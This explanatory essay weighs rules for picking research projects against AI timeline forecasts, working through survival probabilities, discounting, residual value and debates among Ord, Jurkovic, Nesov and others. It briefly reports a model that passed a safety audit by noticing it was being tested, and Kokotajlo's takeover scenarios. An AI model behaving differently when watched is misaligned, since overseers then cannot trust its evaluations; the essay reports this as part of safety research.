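# Choosing research projects by an AI timeline forecast: payoff-time rules and their critics

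## What does a payoff-time rule say?

A payoff-time rule is a way of choosing between research projects by when their results would come into use. People who follow one usually compare that date with a forecast of when artificial intelligence will transform the world, and they avoid or give lower priority to work that would become useful only afterwards. Most of them work in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Some people who think about global health and animal charities have begun to reason the same way, and the logic applies to any research with a long delay before use.

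Suppose a researcher has time for only one of two projects, each of which takes two years. Project A is usable as soon as she finishes it, and she values it at 1. Project B can't be used until six years after she finishes it, perhaps because other people have to build on it first, but if it does come into use it does three times as much good, so its value is 3. Without AI to consider, she would probably choose B. But AI may change the world during the eight years before B is usable, and she doesn't know when.

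AI safety has projects of both kinds. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. Its most ambitious aim, to reverse-engineer a whole network, looks like Project B with a longer wait, since Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes that goal as still far out of reach. The same skills also yield work like Project A. For example, researchers at the AI company Anthropic partly suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to notice that it was being tested, and so repaired a safety audit that the model had been passing for the wrong reason.

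Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on how ideal or artificial agents reason and decide. Its practical uses are much further off than anything in the example. Even Nesov (2025), who defends such work in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, says that human effort alone might not make it practical for decades.

### Payoff time, timelines and survival

A project's payoff time is the time from starting it until its results make a difference, including the time others need to take them up. It is 2 years for A and 8 years for B. Uptake can be a large part of the total. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord allows about five years for a book, which includes planning it, winning a contract, writing it, waiting for the publisher, and then waiting another year or more for enough readers to absorb it. He also lists founding a research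 field, finishing a PhD and training students as things that pay off only after several years, so the question applies to larger decisions than which paper to write next.

AI companies may also never use the research. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, Nikola Jurkovic (2024) advises researchers outside the companies to multiply the importance of a research direction by the probability that a company will implement it. This probability is separate from the chance of finishing in time, since Project A could be ready in two years and never be implemented.

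In this debate, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when transformative AI (discussed below) arrives. People often reduce theirs to a single year, most often the median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. The choice between A and B also depends on the rest of the distribution, which two further quantities make easier to work with.

The survival probability, S(t), is the probability that transformative AI has not arrived by time t. It is 1 today, falls as t grows, and reaches 0.5 at the forecast's median arrival time. Project A depends on S(2) and Project B on S(8).

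The hazard rate is the probability of arrival in the coming year, given that it has not happened yet:

hazard rate in the year after t = (S(t) − S(t+1)) / S(t)

Suppose S(5) is 0.80 and S(6) is 0.72. As of today, the chance that AI arrives in the sixth year is 8%. If AI still hasn't arrived by the start of that year, the chance becomes 0.08 / 0.80, or 10%, because the earlier arrival dates have been ruled out. A steady hazard rate of 10% would shrink S by a tenth every year, but the rate can vary. For a person who expects a breakthrough either soon or not for a long while, it rises and then falls.

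### The arrival of what?

Most people state their timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people can do. Forecasters use different tests for AGI, so two researchers who both name 2032 can be forecasting different events. Jurkovic's test is whether a system can perform 95% of the remote labour that existed in 2022. Ord reproduces forecasts that use other tests, such as replacing 99% of current fully remote jobs, or accomplishing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

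Settling on one definition of AGI helps less than it might seem to, because the boundary becomes harder to identify as AI approaches it. Ord compares the forecaster to hikers who see from the valley that their mountain rises into a cloud. They can sensibly plan for the cloud, but once they are in the mist, nobody can name the step at which they entered it. He thinks AI has already reached this stage. In February 2026 a piece in *Nature* argued that the best current systems should count as AGI, and although Ord would set the bar somewhat higher, he grants that the matter is debatable. Henry Papadatos, who directs the French nonprofit SaferAI, has a related complaint in eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. He thinks the label made sense when AI played only chess or Go but fits badly now that systems are general in messy and incomplete ways. A researcher who had taken "AGI"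 as her deadline could find that it had already passed on somebody's definition, even though Project B was exactly as useful as before.

Jurkovic doubts that the definition matters much. Once AI can automate AI research, he expects systems to meet basically every definition soon afterwards, unless a coordinated slowdown or a catastrophe intervenes. Many people would dispute this empirical prediction. *Not all short timelines are created equal* says that many of those who worry less about AI catastrophe probably expect AGI very soon but think AI will take a very long time to transform the real world. If they are right, Project B could come into use five years after AGI, in a world that still runs much as it does today. A rule that set the deadline at AGI would then have rejected B needlessly.

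For planning, then, the useful threshold is the point at which plans stop working. Ord sets his at transformative AI, meaning AI that brings civilisational change. Examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its goals went astray, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold because plans that come to fruition after it are likely to be seriously disrupted. It is still imprecise, but it bears on the choice between A and B.

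For work meant to reduce the risks from AI itself, even this threshold may be too late. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the relevant date is the point of no return, the day on which people trying to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so. It could come years before any visible takeover. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to make it safe, rivals are about to build their own, and no time remains to persuade them. In another, weaker systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that slowing them down has become politically impossible. He adds that influence might decline over several years, with no single day of loss. So if Project B is a contribution to AI safety and the important decisions are settled in year six, its payoff comes too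 late even if transformative AI arrives only in year nine. S(8), taken from a timeline for transformative AI, would overstate its chances. A project on crop disease, for example, would not necessarily face that earlier deadline.

### Cut-off, discount and window

Under the cut-off rule, the researcher picks a date, often the median of her timeline, and rejects any project whose payoff time runs past it. To screen projects, she needs only that date and an estimate of each project's payoff time. With a cut-off five years away, she rejects B and chooses A. With a cut-off ten years away, both projects pass, and she chooses B because it is worth more. She compares value only among projects that pass, so the five-year cut-off excludes B whether it is worth 3 or 3,000. This is strange if the date is a median, since by her own forecast there is an even chance that AI will not have arrived by then.

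People outside AI safety use the same reasoning. One reply to the forum question *Should global health donors focus on R&D?* assumes even odds of AGI in about four years, concludes that research has little time left to make a difference, and recommends bed nets and cash transfers. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* advises counting only what an intervention does before the shift to transformative AI and valuing everything after it at about zero. This advice covers the value of late effects but leaves the date of the shift open. Combining it with a single date gives the cut-off rule, while combining it with a probability distribution over dates discounts later effects more gradually.

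That gentler version is the discounting rule, under which the researcher multiplies each project's value by the probability that it pays off before transformative AI arrives:

discounted value = value × S(payoff time)

Project A scores 1 × S(2) and Project B scores 3 × S(8). No date excludes B outright. Its value falls in proportion to the risk, and it still beats A if S(8) is more than a third of S(2). This rule needs more inputs than the cut-off rule, which needs only one date. The researcher must estimate a survival probability for each payoff time she is considering and put the values of quite different projects on a common scale, which is perhaps the hardest part.

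*Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* suggests that funders who put present suffering ahead of the far future include an "AGI implied discount rate" when they estimate the cost-effectiveness of slow interventions. In a payoff-time rule, the hazard rate serves as this discount rate. At a steady 10% a year, each extra year of waiting reduces a project's remaining expected value by a tenth.

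The formula also rests on an easily missed assumption that a project has no value if transformative AI arrives before the project pays off. The share of a project's value that would remain in that case is its residual value, r, so using the formula as it stands means setting r to zero.

With a fixed window, the researcher asks only whether a project will pay off within a set number of years, such as the "within ~10 years" that the Google DeepMind team gives as a premise of its work. She needs to know the payoff times and the length of the window. She doesn't necessarily need an AI forecast, because the length can come from elsewhere, such as a view about how long anyone can work usefully without feedback. The window also moves forward each year. A ten-year window ends in 2036 if it starts in 2026 and in 2040 if it starts in 2030, whereas a cut-off at a forecast date of 2036 changes only when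 the forecast does. Both A and B fit inside ten years, so on this version she does B.

In practice people switch between these forms. Jurkovic writes that the only things that matter are those that need to get done before AGI, which is a strict cut-off. He later acknowledges that bets on long timelines exist, and says people should discount them relative to how promising they would look if AGI were 20 years away. These are different policies, because the cut-off can rule out Project B when the discount would not.

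### Why a late result might be worth less

All of this assumes that a project loses value if it misses the date. It might do so for at least three reasons, which call for different responses.

One way a project can lose its value is that its results come too late to influence events. Suppose Project B is a method for checking whether an AI system is safe to release, and companies release the systems that matter in year six. If the method arrives two years later, it can't inform those decisions, even if it is correct. This is the worry behind Kokotajlo's point of no return. If it applies, postponing B is the researcher's worst option. She should prefer A, look for a piece of B that somebody could use within two years, or try to shorten the six-year wait for adoption by finding out who would have to adopt the result and talking to them now.

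Another possibility is that AI will be able to do the same work more cheaply. Here the world gets B's result in any case, and what shrinks is the difference that her two years made. She should postpone. That is the advice of *You should delay engineering heavy research*, which recommends leaving many projects as written plans until AI agents can carry them out. The relevant date is also a different one. AI might become good at B's kind of work long before it transforms anything, and the date will vary with the task: the same essay reports that writing research code has been getting cheaper quickly, while progress on coming up with ideas has been slower. So a single timeline for transformative AI is a poor guide to when this particular loss sets in. (Nesov draws a further conclusion, which is that she might begin B without hoping to finish it, so that future AI researchers have something to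 continue.)

Or the problem that B addresses may no longer exist. *You should delay engineering heavy research* gives a small example, its writer's own 2024 paper on a contest in which some teams attacked language models with hostile prompts and others defended them. The patterns recorded in that paper depended heavily on what those models could do. The models are now out of date, and the writer doubts that the findings will apply to later ones. In such a case, speed helps only if the work is useful while the problem lasts, and waiting for cheaper labour doesn't help at all. If B depends on the details of current systems, the researcher should redesign it around something more durable or drop it.

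This kind of loss can happen without transformative AI. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models, nor transformers, the network design they use. A project with an eight-year payoff time has to survive changes of that size even if transformative AI is still decades away. S(8) doesn't account for those changes, so the discounting rule overvalues B in this respect.

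It is often hard to tell which reason someone has in mind. The reply about global health says only that research has little time to make a difference. This could mean that AI will soon do medical research better than people, in which case a donor might sensibly save some money for much cheaper research later. It could also mean that nothing a donor funds today will matter after the transition, in which case saving money would be a mistake.

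Jurkovic's advice conflates two of the reasons. He tells readers to care only about what needs to get done before AGI, which concerns work that would come too late. He then adds that "AGI can do the rest," which concerns work that AGI will do more easily and assumes that this work will still be worth doing once AGI is here. If Project B is part of the rest, missing the date doesn't make its results worthless, and the researcher has to decide whether any part of it is worth doing herself now.

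## How much value does the risk of finishing too late remove?

The discounting rule multiplies a project's value by the chance that it pays off in time, and it gives a late result no credit at all. That assumption is hardest on slow research, so it makes sense to start there. (Any residual value would help Project B more than Project A.)

The rule also treats a project as paying off on a single day, and most don't. A method for testing AI systems might do a little good every year for a decade. Let v(s) be the value a project produces per year at time s, provided AI has not arrived by then. The arrival of AI ends the flow, so the benefit due at time s has only probability S(s) of ever appearing. Adding up all those moments gives

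expected value = ∫ v(s) S(s) ds

where s runs from the start of the project onwards. The simple product, V × S(t), is the special case in which all of a project's value V arrives at one time t.

### The example at different hazard rates

If the hazard rate is h every year, then S(t) = (1 − h)^t, and a project's expected value is V × (1 − h)^t. Discounting V at a yearly rate d gives V / (1 + d)^t. The two expressions are equal when d = h / (1 − h), so a constant 10% hazard has the same effect as an 11.1% discount rate, and a constant 25% hazard the same effect as a 33.3% rate.

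To compare two projects, the researcher needs only the risk that differs between them. AI that arrives in the first two years ruins both A and B, so B's extra risk is the chance that AI arrives between year 2 and year 8. B is the better choice if its value is more than S(2) / S(8) times A's. At a constant annual hazard h, that break-even multiple is 1 / (1 − h)^6.

| Yearly hazard | Median arrival | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Break-even multiple |
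|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 0.90 | 1.99 | 1.36 |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 0.81 | 1.29 | 1.88 |
| 16.7% | 3.8 years | 0.69 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| 25% | 2.4 years | 0.56 | 0.30 | 5.62 |

At 10%, the median is 6.6 years away and B pays off after 8, so a researcher who uses her median as a cut-off rejects B. But B is worth 1.29 to her and A only 0.81. B would be the better choice even if she had overestimated its value by a third, since before counting the risk of finishing too late, it needs to be only 1.88 times as valuable as A to match it. At 25%, A is the better choice, worth 0.56 against B's 0.30, and B would need to be 5.6 times as valuable before counting the risk to match it.

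The changeover comes at a hazard of about 16.7%, or a median 3.8 years away. A cut-off at the median rules out B as soon as the median is less than eight years away. So for this pair of projects, the two rules give opposite advice to everybody whose median is between 3.8 and 8 years away, a range that includes many people in AI safety.

### A median is not a deadline

The cut-off rule uses the same formula with a survival curve that stays at 1 until the chosen date and then drops to 0, which matches nobody's forecast. At a steady 10% hazard, the chance that AI has not arrived is 50.4% after 6.5 years and 49.4% after 6.7 years. A cut-off at the median gives full credit to a project that pays off after 6.5 years and none to one that pays off after 6.7, although the risks are almost identical. The rule also overvalues fast projects, because it counts A at its full value of 1 when A has a 19%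 chance of finishing too late.

Moving the cut-off date doesn't fix this. At the same 10% hazard, a project worth three times as much as A stays ahead of A if it pays off within 12.4 years, while one worth one and a half times as much must pay off within 5.8 years. The right cut-off therefore depends on the project's value, which the cut-off rule doesn't take into account.

A defender of the rule could say that this is its attraction, because researchers tend to be fond of their own long projects and can justify choosing B by setting its value high enough. That worry is fair, but the break-even multiple partly addresses it, because the researcher doesn't have to say what either project is worth in absolute terms. At a 10% hazard, she only has to judge whether B is about twice as good as A, and she can ask a colleague who has no stake in the answer.

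How a project's benefits are spread over time can matter as much as when they begin. Suppose B's value of 3 arrives evenly from year 8 to year 18, while A's still comes all at once in year 2. At a 10% hazard, B falls from 1.29 to 0.80, just below A. Early by-products have the opposite effect. Suppose a sixth of B's value (0.5 out of 3) comes into use after two years, perhaps as a software tool that others can use. At a 25% hazard, where B was far behind A, this raises B from 0.30 to 0.53, nearly level with A. A researcher with a slow project and a short timeline may do better to look for such a by-product than to abandon the project.

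So far B has taken only two years of her time, with six years of waiting afterwards in which she is free to do other things. Some projects are not like that, and a mathematical theory may need the same person's attention throughout. If B occupies all eight years, its rival is a series of four A projects that pay off in years 2, 4, 6 and 8. At a 10% hazard those are worth

0.81 + 0.66 + 0.53 + 0.43 = 2.43

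and B, still at 1.29, loses badly. It would have to be worth 5.6 times as much as one A. Most of that comes from the cost of her time, though. With no AI in the picture at all, B would need to be worth four times as much as one A, and the hazard raises the requirement from 4 to 5.6. People who say that timelines rule out an eight-year project may really be noticing that eight years is a lot of anyone's career.

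### Why Ord wants a wide distribution

A constant hazard simplifies the arithmetic, but a forecast need not assume one. The right value of S(8) depends on the shape of the researcher's forecast, which is the subject of Ord's essay for Forethought. He thinks most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones.

Ord argues mainly from disagreement. Well-informed people from several fields, with different evidence, have argued about timelines for years without converging. A researcher who settles on a narrow range of years has to believe that the people outside it are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly than she does, but Ord says that between equals this happens half the time. He adds that the experts' own forecasts cover a wide range of years beyond the headline number. At the start of 2026, the forecast of Kokotajlo, a leading proponent of short timelines, peaked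 in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then and a 10% chance that arrival was more than 25 years off.

Part of the apparent disagreement, however, is verbal, since forecasters are dating different events, and Ord himself thinks that many disputes come from people describing different parts of the same distribution. A researcher who has worked through the arguments on both sides may also have good reason to think that one side is mistaken. Ord's argument is compatible with this, but it implies that she should still assign a meaningful probability to being wrong herself.

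His own forecast has a median of 2038, with a 10% chance of arrival within 3 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. His median was still 2038 when the podcast host Wiblin (2026) interviewed him in July, though he also said he could not rule out arrival in nine months.

Ord applies this to a decision of his own. After *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he used to think that there was no time to write another, because a book needs about five years to have its effect. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. A new book would therefore keep 80% of the value he would otherwise have given it, and he now thinks that he had overrated the argument from lack of time. (He had the same worry before writing *The Precipice*, which did come out in time. That is encouraging, but it is a single case that he knows turned out well.)

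The 80% is a little too high if a book's influence lasts for years. Ord's S falls from 0.8 in 2031 to 0.5 in 2038. If the influence were spread evenly over that period and S fell in a straight line, the book would keep about 65% of its value. But the alternatives lose value too. A project that pays off in three years keeps 90% on his forecast, so a book that has its whole effect at five years has to be only about 1.13 times as valuable to match it.

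He then offers a broader guess. If somebody's best option would take 5 to 10 years to pay off, he thinks it would still be their best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. His reason is that a person's best option is quite often several times better than their second best, which sounds plausible, though nobody seems to have measured it. His S(10) must be somewhere near 0.6, so if survival were the only adjustment, a ten-year project would stay in first place whenever it was more than about 1.7 times as good as something usable today. If best options are often several times better, one might expect them to stay first more than half the time. His estimate may be lower because it also takes into account that AI safety work is more neglected now than it will be later.

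### What do current forecasts imply?

Many public statements about timelines aren't useful for this purpose. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), an article on the news site Defense One, reports that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Someone who believes that could have an S(8) of 0.1 or 0.8. The researcher needs at least two or three points on the distribution, and must also know which event the forecaster meant.

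In early 2026, Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord splits the forecast by American presidential term: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The median was 2030, so S(5), the probability that such AI would not arrive within five years, was just under 0.5. Interpolating within the terms puts S(10) at about 0.26.

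Other forecasts from the same circle concern an earlier milestone, the automated coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as AI so useful that a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. In the project's August update, Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder existing by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. His model had given 70% and nearly 90%, but he thought those figures too confident. He did on a small scale what Ord recommends and lowered them, partly to allow for things the model had missed.

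Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, forecast a much later date. In 2025 he gave about a 30% chance that AI would fully automate remote work within ten years, with a median of about twenty years. Extending Nvidia's revenue growth at the same rate would have given him seven or eight years, but he expected it to slow, as happened to internet companies after 2000. He also doubted that AI could speed up its own development much through better software alone. The forum member who reposted his essay concluded that, if Erdil is right, slow mathematical programmes that build one result on another have time to work.

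The largest recent survey is later again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel surveyed in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the same experts expect it by 2039 with 25% probability, by 2050 with 50% and by 2065 with 75%. People often quote the 2050 as the experts' median, but it leaves out the one chance in five that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying the figures together gives a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, which pushes the overall median to the late 2050s. That makes S(5) and S(10) both at least 0.8. (Multiplying the medians of two answers is rough, since no single panelist need hold the resulting forecast.)

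| Forecast | What arrives | S(5) | S(10) | Multiple a ten-year project needs against one usable today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder, at the fastest feasible pace | about 0.33 | under 0.2 | over 5 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | just under 0.5 | about 0.26 | about 4 |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | 0.8 | about 0.6 | about 1.7 |
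| Erdil, 2025 | Full automation of remote work | no figure | 0.7 | about 1.4 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | at least 0.8 | at least 0.8 | at most 1.25 |

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, doesn't fit neatly into the table. Ord describes its community forecast for AGI as very broad, with the same early peak and long tail as the others. He also reproduces a chart from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in which the average forecast had fallen to about five years. If we read that average as a median, S(5) was near 0.5 when the chart was current, but the chart doesn't give S(10).

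The thresholds account for some of the differences between rows. The Forecasting Research Institute's demanding definition of AGI requires a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI could upset many research plans before it met that definition. A second question in the same survey comes closer to transformative AI. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact on society by 2040 will be as large as agriculture's or larger. That implies a survival probability of about 0.65 in 2040, lower than the 0.8 that their AGI forecast gives for 2039.

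Using the automated coder as the milestone leads to the opposite error. A researcher who used Halstead's figures as her S(t) would discount too heavily, because AI that writes all of a company's software has not yet transformed the world, and because Halstead assumes that only technical difficulty slows development. Ord suggested to Wiblin that even a superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant new graduate and need six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to perform at a senior level.

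The forecasts differ less in what they imply for research than their medians suggest. Kokotajlo's early-2026 median and the overall median of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are more than 25 years apart. Yet to be worth as much as a project that pays off in five years, one that pays off in ten needs less than twice the value on Kokotajlo's forecast and at most 1.25 times the value on the experts' forecast. Project B is worth more than Project A even on Kokotajlo's forecast, although B pays off well after his median. His S(2) was about 0.8 and his S(8) about 0.33, so A was worth roughly 0.8 and B roughly 1.0.

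### What if the forecast is early and narrow?

Forecasts have moved since then. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human research team working without AI. They changed their minds because the evaluation group METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic is now about twice its historical rate.

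A researcher who is confident of an early date can accept every formula above and still keep her cut-off. Ord quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in February 2025 that AI amounting to a new country of highly intelligent people would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". If "almost certainly" means 95%, then S(8) is at most 0.05 and B is worth at most 0.15. A is then the better project unless she thinks such AI is very likely to arrive within two years. The cut-off rule gives her the same answer as the discounting rule with much less work, and the two could differ only for a project with an enormous payoff.

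As arithmetic this is correct. It works because so little probability is left after the cut-off, though, and an early median doesn't guarantee that. (A very early median causes a different problem for the cut-off rule. If the median is a year away, the rule rejects A as well as B and gives no way of choosing between them.)

In the 2025 exchange *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Abram, a fellow researcher of Tsvi's, gave about a 60% chance of AGI within five years. Tsvi thought that was far too confident, and also noticed that the yearly chance in Abram's forecast seemed to drop sharply after those five years. Someone who expected a steady risk would give each later year much the same chance.

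Abram agreed and gave two reasons. Progress at the time depended on exponentially growing investment in computing, which he didn't think could continue past 2030 without something extreme happening. And if nothing dramatic had happened by then, that would be evidence that the current approach to AI wasn't going to work. So he had two scenarios in mind, one short and one long.

In the example, if the 60% is spread evenly over five years, the hazard is 16.7% a year. Assume it then drops to 3%, a figure chosen only to illustrate a sharp fall. The median is 3.8 years away, which made A and B exactly equal when the hazard was steady. Now S(8) is 0.37, and B is worth 1.10 while A is worth 0.69. The researcher is as confident of early AI as before, but if AI doesn't come early, it will probably take a long time, so B has time to pay off. A confident short timeline of this kind is a reason against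 projects that pay off in year 4 or 5, but a much weaker reason against continuing from there to year 8.

Tsvi's own view favours B even more strongly. He put the chance that the AI companies' work would lead to AGI by 2030 below 4%. He thought general intelligence probably needs several ideas that nobody has had yet, and he saw no strong evidence that researchers had found most of the ideas it needs. He argued that someone who doesn't know how many are missing should spread her forecast over a long period. Abram replied that this argument proves too much, since a similar one, made before anyone had built a bridge, would seem to show that bridges were a long way off.

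Later evidence has favored Abram on one point. In 2025 he and Tsvi agreed that language models did badly on really novel problems. By the following July, Ord and Wiblin were discussing an AI system's disproof of a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The disproof connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related. Ord found it impressive, though he still doubted that AI could work out which questions are worth asking or invent new theories. The result weakens Tsvi's case for putting almost no probability on early AI. It is much weaker evidence that the probability of late AI is close to zero, which the cut-off rule requires.

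Abram also admitted that his timeline depended on whom he had last spoken to. After talking to Tsvi, his median was decades away, and after talking to Kokotajlo, it was a few years. A researcher in his position would be unwise to plan around the forecast she happens to hold this month. She could mix the forecasts instead, in proportion to how likely she thinks each is to be right:

S(t) = (1 − q) × S_narrow(t) + q × S_wide(t)

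where q is the weight she gives to the wider forecast. Suppose that her narrow forecast has S(2) = 0.3 and S(8) = 0.01. On that forecast alone, A beats B by ten to one. For the wide forecast take Ord's, which gives an S(2) of about 0.93 and an S(8) of about 0.67. The two projects come out equal when q is 0.2. So even if she is 80% sure of the narrow forecast, B is as good a choice as A. The narrow forecast contributes almost nothing to B's value, and nearly all of it comes from the one chance in five that she is wrong about timelines.

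The main disagreement is over whether she can put q much lower than that, and the people who follow the subject most closely have not settled it. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reviewed the November forecasts and agreed with their direction, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He calls a plan bad if it assumes more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, and equally bad if it fails when the arrival comes later. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing far worse on real work than the influential forecasts imply, and that the gap grew between June and October. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of expert forecast and finds none reliable enough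 to rule early AGI in or out.

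## Is research that pays off after transformative AI worthless?

A researcher who can't rule out early AI still has to decide what a project would be worth if early AI came. Instead of giving a late result no credit, she can put her own estimate of its residual value, r, into the formula:

expected value = V × [S(t) + r(1 − S(t))]

With probability S(t), the project pays off in time and is worth V. Otherwise, AI arrives first and the project is worth rV. Its expected value is therefore V × [r + (1 − r)S(t)]. The rV part doesn't depend on her forecast.

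It takes very little residual value to change the choice between A and B. At a 25% hazard, where A was well ahead, giving both projects the same r changes their scores to

A: 1 × [0.5625 + 0.4375r]

B: 3 × [0.1001 + 0.8999r]

and B overtakes A once r exceeds about 0.12. B gains more from r because it is worth three times as much as A and is twice as likely to be late.

A higher hazard doesn't raise this requirement much, because AI then becomes more likely to arrive before A pays off too. If the hazard is constant, B never needs an r above about 0.14. Even on the worst forecast for B, in which AI is certain to arrive between year 2 and year 8, an r of one third is enough. Someone who thinks late results keep more than a third of their value can therefore choose B without forecasting when AI will arrive.

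A single r combines two different cases. B takes two years of work and then six years of waiting, so AI may overtake it before or after the work is finished. At a 25% hazard, these are about equally likely (44% and 46%). If unfinished work is worth nothing in either project, B must keep about 19% of its value when overtaken after completion to match A. The comparison therefore depends a good deal on whether unfinished research is worth anything.

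### When does a late result keep its value?

Residual value is zero if AI causes a catastrophe that leaves nobody to use the result, so r should be lowered in proportion to that risk. A researcher who thinks transformative AI has a 20% chance of causing such a catastrophe should lower her estimate of r by about a fifth, which still leaves most of it.

Such research is also worth almost nothing if AI would reach the same result anyway, at no real cost and with no harmful delay. This is probably true of a routine literature review. Much AI safety work risks losing its value either way, since nobody can use it if AI goes badly, and the problem may be gone if AI turns out to be safe. David Manheim, commenting on Nesov's post, argued that the problem might remain, because superintelligence could still be a long way off when something like AGI arrives, and making the earlier systems safe doesn't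 necessarily help with the later ones.

A moderate r fits cases in which AI could redo the work, but only after a delay that matters, or in which it would use the result as a starting point. An r can also exceed one. For example, controls on buying the ingredients for biological weapons do limited good while most would-be attackers also lack the knowledge. If AI supplies the knowledge, the ingredients become the main obstacle, and the same controls do more good. If B were a project like this, with an r of 1.5, a 25% hazard would raise its value from 3 to 4.35, so a shorter timeline would be a reason to do it.

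### Nesov's case for unfinished theory

In a short post in April 2025, Nesov argued that AI systems will at some point begin to do alignment research (research on making AI pursue the goals people intend), perhaps first as assistants and later alone. Somebody will then have to choose what they work on, and the obvious candidates will be directions that people have already described clearly enough to hand over. Any research done now changes that list, and even a hopelessly incomplete programme can be given to an AI in a prompt.

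People can direct AI researchers well only to the extent that they already understand the research directions they are choosing between. Partial progress in the last years or months before AI takes over the work therefore helps people direct it. Without that progress, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory. Interpretability and AI control, the study of how to get useful work out of AI systems that may not be trustworthy, are more likely to have uses soon.

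His argument requires a gap between the first AI systems that can do serious research and the point at which research stops making a difference, but it doesn't require long timelines. If the gap is long enough for AI to finish the theory, the project may even produce useful results before that point, because AI would have sped it up.

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of a useful gap at 50%. If the gap occurs, she thinks there is a 40% chance that somebody would set capable AI researchers to work on her direction, and that her partial theory would then do 60% of the good she had hoped for from the finished one. Multiplying these figures gives an r of 0.12, almost exactly what B needs at a 25% hazard. The figures are only illustrative, but none is extravagant. Most objections to Nesov are reasons to think that one or more of these figures should be much lower.

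### Who would direct the AI researchers?

Jurkovic's reply to Nesov is relevant to the 40%. He argues that AI agents will pursue a research direction only if the leaders of an AI company choose it, or if those leaders defer to agents that choose it. He expects programmes that the leaders don't respect to get nothing. He therefore advises people with long-term bets to build their credibility and develop a widely accepted account of how their research would help. He also advises them to stay on good terms with the companies, which may for a while want human experts to supervise large numbers of agents. He allows that agents might recognise the worth of an unpopular programme and persuade the leaders to support it, but he doesn't count on it.

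The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought Jurkovic was wrong about who would decide what AI works on. He argued that no company stays far ahead for long, so if even one sells access to its models, outsiders can use nearly the best AI for whatever they like. On this view, people should themselves get good at using AI to do research.

Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies would still control the computing power. He expects them to use far more of it on their own projects once AI can automate research, leaving outsiders unable to compete. He also pointed out that finishing safety research sooner doesn't help if dangerous AI arrives sooner still. Wentworth doubted that alignment research would run short of computing power. He added that building models and using them are different skills, so companies would have good commercial reasons to keep selling.

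Thane Ruthenis saw reasons they might stop. A model that is very useful for cyberattacks could bring lawsuits and political pressure, and one that can run a business unaided might earn its owner more if kept in-house. He added that if progress speeds up, being 90 days behind the leading company could mean a gap as large as that between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

Later events give some support to both sides. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, who were based mainly at universities and the UK AI Security Institute, had a leading commercial model work on research questions they chose, with $3,000 of model credits for each. That is the kind of access Wentworth predicted. But they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the abilities of its model Fable 5 in frontier AI research. That restriction is close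 to what Ruthenis expected.

Theorists are probably less exposed to this than people who need to train large models, since theory mostly needs a capable model and time. Teixeira's point about relative speed still applies to them. Jurkovic's advice seems worth taking even for someone who agrees with Wentworth, because if outsiders can explain a programme clearly to company leaders, they can also explain it clearly to an AI.

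### Bad ideas and untrustworthy assistants

Charbel-Raphaël agreed with Nesov that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but asked how much better. He guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about a tenth as useful.

This could cover the whole loss, including the risk of being late, in which case it penalizes B no more than the discounting rule does at a 25% hazard. It could also mean that a late result keeps a tenth of its value. Then r is 0.1, and B scores 0.57 against 0.61 for A, which is close enough that a small error in any of the inputs would reverse the ranking.

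He would probably deny that B is worth three times as much as A. His main complaint is that researchers who spend their time on theory give up other work, such as work on policy or the safety of existing systems. He also suspected that theorists like the argument because it lets them carry on as before. He may well be right, but theorists' motives aren't evidence of what AI researchers will do with their theories.

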